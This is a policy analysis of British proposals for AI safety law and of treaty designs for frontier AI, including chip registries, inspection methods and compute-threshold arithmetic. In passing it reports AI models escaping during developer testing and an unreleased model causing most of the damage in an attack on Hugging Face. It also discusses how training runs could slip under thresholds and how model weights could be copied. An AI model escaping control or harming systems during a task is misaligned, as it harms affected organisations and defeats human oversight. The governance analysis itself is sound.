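### Ten weaknesses and a new regulator

The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, most of which correspond to a past event or an existing practice.

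| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | OpenAI's chief executive decides what remaining risk to accept |
| No legal power to see models | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
| No independent verification of safety claims | OpenAI chose which records its outside investigators could read |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
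| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Each developer judges its own models against its own thresholds |
| No compulsory incident reports | OpenAI told the public eight weeks after its first warning |
| No power to stop a model | AISI cannot block a release |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded |
| Poor liability rules and routes to redress | Developers can pass liability on to the firms that use their systems |
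| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former staff described contracts that discourage people from speaking |

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator to enforce it. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service. A material change in a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The powers over training and testing matter most, because they would cover the period when OpenAI's models escaped.

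Under this plan the regulator would be separate from AISI. A good argument for this is that companies speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish them. De Zoete had credited AISI's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test important models. But the separation would protect those relationships only partly, since the regulator would need AISI's findings and the companies would know that. The two bodies would also compete for the same few specialists.

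Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build a British industry of private testers, which the national accreditation service could certify. That might supply some of the independent checks the committee wants. It would also make AISI partly responsible for the testers' commercial success, so a separate regulator would be a better judge of their work.

### Who would set the limits

The committee says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Under its plan, AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would set the limits and the regulator would enforce them. Voters could trace these limits to a minister, unlike the risk limits for British nuclear plants, which officials set.

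That minister might also be responsible for promoting AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works both in the Cabinet Office and in the business department. The committee's wording also leaves open whether Parliament would vote on the limits or only question the minister who had set them. Questioning alone would be weak control over something this important, so a bill should require a vote.

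The committee presents safety law as good for growth, on the grounds that businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It says AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. With an economy of about £2.9 trillion, the two ends of the range give

£2.9 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1) ≈ £400 billion

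£2.9 trillion × (1.004^10 − 1) ≈ £120 billion

Both figures estimate what AI might add in total, without showing how much of that depends on a safety law. The ten weaknesses are a better argument for the bill.

### The human rights committee and the superintelligence bill

Two months earlier, on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called for a broader law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed a 14-month inquiry with ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It deals mainly with harms that AI already causes, such as sexualised deepfakes and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found that large developers can pass legal liability to their customers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

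The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, as the committee explains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, and the law would ban some uses outright. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says the proposed bans would also cover developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not think new law was essential and told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

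Both committees want a statute and a regulator, but they have different regulators in mind. One regulator would focus on dangerous training runs, and the other on matters such as face recognition and automated decisions about workers. A single body could do both, though daily complaints might leave it too little time for rare catastrophic risks.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", and commit Britain to seek an international ban. The definition of superintelligence, as given in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, covers any AI system that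 could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round the human authorities.

This definition is narrower than the one in the American bill from Sanders and Casar, because a coding model does not qualify just by outperforming people. But a regulator could hardly test for the required ability before someone had built the system, so in practice the British bill would depend on its list of precursors, as the American one does.

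More than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, have backed calls for a ban on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative*. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government. Such bills get only a few Fridays a year, and opponents can often block one by talking until time runs out. The Commons listed the second reading for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

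### Why the government refuses

Labour promised comprehensive AI legislation when Keir Starmer was prime minister, but never produced a bill. Andy Burnham, who replaced him in the summer of 2026, has not introduced one either. His government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to have an AI model turned off in an emergency.

Ministers used to argue mainly that the law should regulate AI where people use it. In April 2026, Narayan answered a written question about safety assessments for dangerous systems by saying that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach suits software for hospitals or banks, which already have regulators, but it doesn't cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

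The latest reasons for not legislating concern Britain's limited power over AI developers. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that no one country could legislate for frontier AI, because it comes from the United States and, after a delay, from China. If Britain compelled developers to accept tests, it might lose access to their models. He said that having rules and "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having all the developers and no rules. He was responding to a question about the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who had suggested the day before that developers must allow independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

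Reynolds is right that a British statute cannot stop a training run in Texas. His point about access is weaker. The European Union passed a law with heavy fines, and most large Western developers agreed to follow its code. A company would give up less by leaving Britain, because the EU has more than six times its population. But OpenAI and Anthropic had just asked MPs for binding rules and seem unlikely to leave over modest ones. The greater danger is that the American government cuts Britain off. It did so twice in 2026, with the export controls on Fable 5 in June and the request about AISI in September, even though Britain had no AI law for it to object to. Britain also has a developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

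### What Parliament can find out

The October hearing showed the value and the limits of summoning witnesses. Former employees could speak in public, and nobody can sue them in a British court over the evidence they gave to Parliament. The committee also got officials to admit that the government had not decided how or when to act. But the companies sent policy staff, who may not know what is happening in a research team. A committee can also do little about a refusal. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons inquiry into disinformation and suffered no penalty.

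Committees can also demand papers. Even an ordinary letter can produce information. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that de Zoete acknowledged in a letter to Byrne that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. The formal power is much stronger when the papers are in Britain. In November 2018 the disinformation inquiry learned that an American businessman visiting London had with him internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. An officer of the Commons escorted him to Parliament, he handed them over, and the committee published many of them. If he had stayed in California, the committee would have had no power over him or the documents.

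Parliament scrutinises spending more routinely. The Commons approves each department's spending, and the Public Accounts Committee checks how the money was used, with help from the National Audit Office. In March 2025 the committee reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date, which was holding back the use of AI. It could use the same methods to check whether AISI pays enough to keep its staff, but not to find out what a private developer spends on safety. MPs also cannot vote AISI more money than ministers ask for.

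Members who cannot pass their own bill can try to amend the government's. In 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require AI developers to reveal the copyright works they trained on. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the requirement each time. The peers gave way in June, but the government had to promise an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. Even failed amendments can therefore get the government to provide information. Members could also try to add rules on frontier AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explains that the bill, as it stands, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty would fall on the organisation attacked, not on the developer whose model carried out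 the attack.

Most statutes leave details to ministers, who fill them in by regulations. Parliament can reject regulations but usually cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected any in 1979. For example, in 2023 peers changed the Online Safety Bill so that its strictest duties could cover small but dangerous websites as well as large ones. In 2025 ministers set thresholds that left out the small sites, and these took effect unchanged despite peers' objections. Ministers could set a compute threshold for AI in the same way. Debates on regulations oblige a minister to give reasons, but to control the result, Parliament would have to write minimum requirements into the act itself.

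The Intelligence and Security Committee handles secret material and questions the intelligence agencies in private. It could ask them what they know about a model's use in cyberattacks, which no public hearing would reveal. But the prime minister can remove passages from its reports and decides when they are published. Downing Street received the committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019, before a general election, but the public did not see it until the following July. A parliament that relied on a closed group to oversee AI would also risk repeating the experience of the American Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose privileged members became champions of the nuclear industry.

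Members also need to understand the evidence they hear. Parliament has its own science office and research libraries, and committees can hire specialists. The human rights committee took advice from Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham. It also heard from two American academics on the same day (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Ethan Mollick studies the use of AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody may be able to control advanced AI, so members could compare very different views. These advisers can spot a weak answer, but none of them can test an unreleased model. Parliament depends on AISI for those tests, and AISI is part of the government that Parliament is supposed to check.

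Citizens' assemblies are used for a different sort of question. In 2020 six Commons committees brought together 108 randomly selected people to consider how Britain should reach its climate target. The Home Affairs Committee has also used a group of citizens to work out principles for immigration. A campaign group organised the People's Panel on AI, in which eleven randomly chosen people followed the debates around the 2023 summit. Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 people on AI in 2024.

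An assembly can show how people weigh faster medical research against a small chance of disaster after they have heard the arguments, which an opinion poll rarely does. It can't determine whether a model is dangerous, and its results depend on who picks the experts and frames the question. Even with perfect random selection, a vote among 108 people also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and a vote among eleven has one of nearly 30. MPs would do best to treat an assembly's reasons as evidence and not rely on a narrow vote.

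### Agreement abroad or law at home

On 30 November Burnham faced the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees. According to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out parts of a letter from AISI. AISI was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

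Burnham responded by seeking international agreement first. He wants humans to be able to notice and step in when AI goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and safeguards to stop criminals from using AI. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says he will put these aims at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, in a proposed "Manchester Compact", and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. In the meantime, he asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing.

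The business committee also wants an international agreement, and has asked ministers to publish their negotiating aims within three months. But it insists the talks must not delay protection at home. Its proposals for incident reports and independent checks closely resemble two of Burnham's aims, so much of the disagreement is about timing and legal force.

Burnham's order is defensible because most of the companies are foreign, and a common rule would give them no reason to move. But Business Standard reports that President Trump has already called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". If Britain waits for an agreement that includes the United States, Trump will in effect decide whether Parliament may legislate. The slow history of the nuclear treaties is also discouraging.

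Britain could impose some duties without other countries' consent. It could protect whistleblowers in London offices, require incident reports from any developer that sells in Britain, and regulate training in British data centres. It would find it harder to make an American company pause training, and the government is right to want a treaty for that.

Neither committee can compel the government to introduce a bill. By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months. The deadline for the human rights report passed in November without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The reply to the business committee is due in January 2027, and that committee has kept its inquiry open so that it can return to unanswered questions and recall witnesses.

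## Treaties on AI: agreements in force and proposals

Burnham wants an international agreement before he considers a British law. Governments have finished only one treaty devoted to AI, which is not yet in force and would leave each country to deal with most of the dangers he described.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024.

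The Council of Europe (2024) wrote the duties in general terms. Each member must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess the risks, require tests before first use "where appropriate", give people whose rights are violated a way to complain, and set up an independent body to check compliance. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Members report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards. The conference can make recommendations, but it cannot inspect a developer or punish a government.

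The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption that applies whatever kind of organisation does the work. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a government could argue that the convention covers such tests, but it would have to show whose rights were at stake.

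The Council of Europe's AI convention imposes its full duties on public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later. Norway and the EU chose the full duties, which the EU applies through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

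Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains how these gaps arose. American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector, because Congress had not regulated private AI. Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The EU tried and failed to have the convention cover companies unless a government opted out. American officials did want the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights would find it hard to join. But EU countries had just removed national security from the AI Act, and they gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in a treaty.

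The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October, none of the other 20 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, had done so. Signing does oblige a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification. But Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signing also gives governments a reputation for supporting the treaty without having to change their laws. It adds that some may hesitate to ratify because ratification would start the work of the conference, which could gradually turn vague principles into shared expectations.

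The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have signed, and those four could bring it into force. If they ratified on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the EU would be the only party with a large AI industry.

### The UN panel and the Manchester Compact

The UN has two newer bodies, and neither can make binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI each year without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A panel like this can still help prepare for a treaty. Governments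 set up a similar one on climate change in 1988 and agreed a framework treaty four years later.

Burnham is working through the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he told MPs he wants in the Manchester Compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that is used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

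Burnham bases his case for urgency on a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and AISI wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If AISI is right, the timetable is a problem, because leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, by which time developers may have replaced their current models several times. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

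The compact would probably not be binding. The government has not announced its legal form, and Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form it will take. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that in September Burnham praised the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then carried out itself. The G20 cannot make law. The AI principles it adopted in 2019 were expressly non-binding (Turobov, 2025, *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*).

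Financial regulation shows that countries can adopt common rules without a treaty. After 2008, governments agreed tougher capital standards for banks, known as Basel III, and most large economies wrote them into their own rules. But bank regulators already had the legal powers to do this. Neither Britain nor the United States has a frontier AI regulator with such powers, so their legislatures would have to create one before they could apply an agreement made in Manchester in the same way. British ministers have been putting off that decision.

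### What Washington and Beijing have said

The American government opposes international control of AI. At the UN in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States did not attend that year's G20 summit in Johannesburg or join the leaders' declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, though partly because of quarrels with the host country. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

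China publicly supports making the UN the main forum for AI governance. It voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Its action plan from the same month includes joint work on testing for risks but no foreign inspections. China also objects to the American export controls that keep the best AI chips from its companies, so it is unlikely to welcome a treaty built on those controls. Supporting a UN process that cannot bind anyone commits China to little, and nobody has yet tested whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

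The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

One official told Politico that Britain might need something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could have more influence than its members' AI companies alone would give it, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers. But these places depend on the United States for their defence, so they seem very unlikely to withhold equipment to make Washington accept a treaty.

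### Four designs for a treaty

Researchers have proposed stronger agreements, which differ mainly in whom they would inspect and how they would punish violations.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. Like the IAEA, it would promote peaceful uses of its technology, in this case AI, and it would help governments enforce a few global red lines, such as one against systems that nobody can control.

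In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each national regulator met a minimum standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Each country's own officials would still inspect its companies, which makes the plan easier to accept but also easier to evade.

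Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them itself. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Chips go out of date within a few years at most, so stockpiling them would not protect a country from the restriction for long. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

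MIRI published a draft treaty against superintelligence in 2025. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (an Nvidia model from 2022). It would also ban some research, since better methods could make the training limit useless. Sobel's bill would commit Britain to seek an international ban, but does not include a draft treaty.

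| Proposal | Members | What triggers action | Who inspects | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency | Any state | A breach of a global red line | The agency, alongside national authorities | Action by member states |
| Trager's certification | Any state that meets the standard | A national regulator that falls short | An international body audits regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
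| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | American allies at first | Frontier training runs, or large purchases of chips | The agency checks companies and data centres | No more advanced chips |
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China, then others | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or banned research | An international inspectorate with constant monitoring | Trade sanctions; in the last resort, sabotage or force |

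Withholding chips would be a strong sanction against a country that imports them, such as the United Arab Emirates, but it would do nothing to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and train most of the leading models. China is already under export controls, and Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer it a way to get them lifted, which might be a stronger incentive than a threat. So the second and third designs could spread rules that the United States had already accepted, but they give it little reason to accept any. MIRI logically starts with the two rivals, and it admits that the political will for its design does not yet exist.

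### How inspectors would check

An inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so verification has to combine several methods.

1. **Count the chips.** Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and a registry records every sale. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies (Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. The last recorded owner has to account for a missing chip. Inspectors can also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 km away.
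2. **Monitor the data centres.** Satellites can see large buildings and their cooling equipment, and power companies know how much electricity they use. Operators would report what their chips were doing. Inspectors could then send random chips a demanding puzzle, which a chip that was busy with an undeclared run could not solve in time.
3. **Inspect the training runs.** In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector picks two neighbouring copies at random, repeats the training between them, and sees whether the first turns into the second. If it does, the developer probably ran the computation it declared. Testers can also examine the model's capabilities before training ends.
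4. **Protect people who report violations.** A secret run would need engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. The risk to them can be severe. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could give staff a confidential channel to the inspectorate, forbid members to punish them, and offer them asylum.

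Random checks are surprisingly efficient when the violation is large. Suppose that a country has registered 100,000 chips and moved 14,300 of them to a secret site. The chance that 20 random checks all miss the gap is

(1 − 0.143)^20 ≈ 0.05

so inspectors would notice it 95% of the time. These checks reveal nothing about chips that never entered the registry, which is why the count has to start at the factory.

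### How many chips a large run needs

The figure of 14,300 comes from a calculation that any inspectorate would have to make. Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the one in California's law. Nvidia's B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds. For a run of 90 days the developer needs

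10^26 ÷ (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 90) ≈ 14,300 chips

A 30-day run would take about 43,000 chips. At around 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, the 90-day run would draw about 29 megawatts, which is as much as a small town and difficult to hide from an electricity company.

At 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, the same calculation gives 1,430 chips and about 3 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. It also helps explain MIRI's limit of 16 chips, since 16 H100s, each less than half as fast as a B200, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

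The check weakens as training gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been cutting the computation needed for a given performance by almost two-thirds a year. Suppose that it keeps falling threefold each year. The number of chips needed to match the original model in 90 days would then be

14,300 → 4,800 → 1,600 → 530

after one, two and three years. By the third year the run would use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Training at lower precision can roughly halve the number of chips again. Inspectors could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to visit far more data centres, most of them harmless. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if methods improved a great deal or if developers could spread a run over many small sites.

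Copying is a worse problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. A single server with eight B200s has enough memory to run it. An inspectorate that could reliably find 14,300 chips would have almost no chance of finding eight. A treaty on training therefore also needs strict rules on the security of weights, and it can do little about models that their developers have already released for anyone to download.

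### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In November 2026 the European Parliament asked for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. Critics have several objections to the non-proliferation model.

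Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies build frontier AI, and they may resist inspections to protect their trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied for that reason in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Inspecting private companies is still possible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year, and the chemical industry helped to design the procedure. However, chemical companies had little to lose because they did not want to sell nerve gas, whereas an AI developer's most dangerous model may also be its most profitable.

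Software is also easier to copy than plutonium. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, and that training one still takes vast amounts of equipment and electricity. That is a good reason to regulate training, before there is a model to copy. Regulating training does not help after a model leaks, so a treaty is more likely to delay the spread of a dangerous capability than to prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if developers and governments used it to improve their defences.

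Treaties also have to account for AI's civilian value, since more than a billion people use AI, while very few ever needed enriched uranium. The best way to protect that value is to keep the rules narrow. Advanced AI chips were only about one in 400,000 chips when Belfield made his proposal in 2024, so a registry could ignore phones, cars and office computers. MIRI's treaty would sacrifice much more of that value because it would stop companies from training better models for any purpose.

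The objection that AI changes too quickly is the hardest to answer, because the chip calculation above could be badly out of date in two years. A treaty can put such numbers in an annex that members can revise quickly. But someone has to notice that a number is wrong, and the first people to know usually work for the developers.

Governments also disagree about how serious the risks are. Belfield hopes that model testing will settle part of this dispute. AISI's letter shows how it might, since an official tester's judgement led a prime minister to propose an agreement, although it has not visibly persuaded the American president.

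The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* draws a gloomier lesson from the Council of Europe's exemptions, arguing that UN talks may not produce a binding treaty on AI at all. It compares those talks with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Supporters of the nuclear ban kept it strict, and none of the countries that mattered most joined. The Council of Europe's negotiators instead weakened their text until the United States would sign it, but the United States has still not ratified it.

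### Who controls the treaty-makers

Governments usually negotiate treaties in private. Hoxtell recounts that only states could join the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, and that its documents were classified. Officials said that this saved time and let them speak frankly, since positions had been leaking. Campaigners had little time to comment on the drafts that negotiators circulated, but they won a requirement for governments to assess AI's effects on human rights. Company representatives largely stopped attending once they saw that the text would not cause them problems.

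Parliaments review treaties at the end of the process. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negotiators had finished the text two years earlier, and MEPs could accept or refuse it but not change it. In Britain the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The Commons can object and delay ratification, but no vote is necessary. The US Senate has more power, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

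Some of these agreements and proposals leave out many countries. The Council of Europe convention is open to the Council's members and to states that helped to write it. Other countries can join only after it is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so about half of the UN's members are not represented in it, even through a regional body. A voter in Bangladesh or Chile faces the same danger from an escaped model as a voter in California, but neither the compact nor a treaty between the United States and China would give Bangladesh or Chile a say. Chesterman's agency would be the most inclusive, because any state could join. Belfield proposes sharing some of the benefits of AI with countries that lack it. They would probably welcome that, but access to a model would not let them decide how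 much risk its developer may take.

### Making a treaty answerable

Legislatures could take part earlier by setting a mandate before talks begin. The Danish parliament's European affairs committee does this for important EU negotiations, and ministers have to return to it if they want to go beyond the mandate. The US Congress has often set objectives for trade talks and, in return, promised to vote on the result without amending it. A mandate for an AI treaty could specify the most important points, such as whether inspectors may enter data centres and whether the rules cover internal deployment, and leave the bargaining to diplomats.

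The Council of Europe convention is also hard to amend. A change takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could hold up all the others. That would be too slow for updating a compute threshold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better model. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

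An AI treaty could likewise put its thresholds and testing methods in a technical annex. As with other delegation, officials might make a political choice and call it a technical one. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, for example, could bring many more companies under inspection. Governments could send each proposed change to their parliaments and let it take effect after, say, 90 days unless a fixed share of members objected. Review conferences could handle larger questions. NPT review conferences take place every five years, which would be too slow for AI. Every year or two would be more suitable, with the inspectors' findings published beforehand so that legislators could question ministers about them.

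The conditions for entering into force and for withdrawal matter as much. An AI treaty with a low bar for entry into force could take effect without any of the main developers' countries, while a high bar could prevent it from ever taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because not all of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have ratified it. A treaty limiting AI training could reasonably require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other countries.

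Any party can leave the Council of Europe convention on about three months' notice without giving a reason. If a treaty limiting AI training had the same rule, a government could prepare during the notice period and finish a 90-day training run soon after leaving. A longer notice period would help, as would a rule that chips bought under the treaty stay under inspection after a country leaves.

Leaving a treaty also needs democratic control. In 1972 the Senate approved a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but Congress could attach the same condition to an AI treaty when it approves one.
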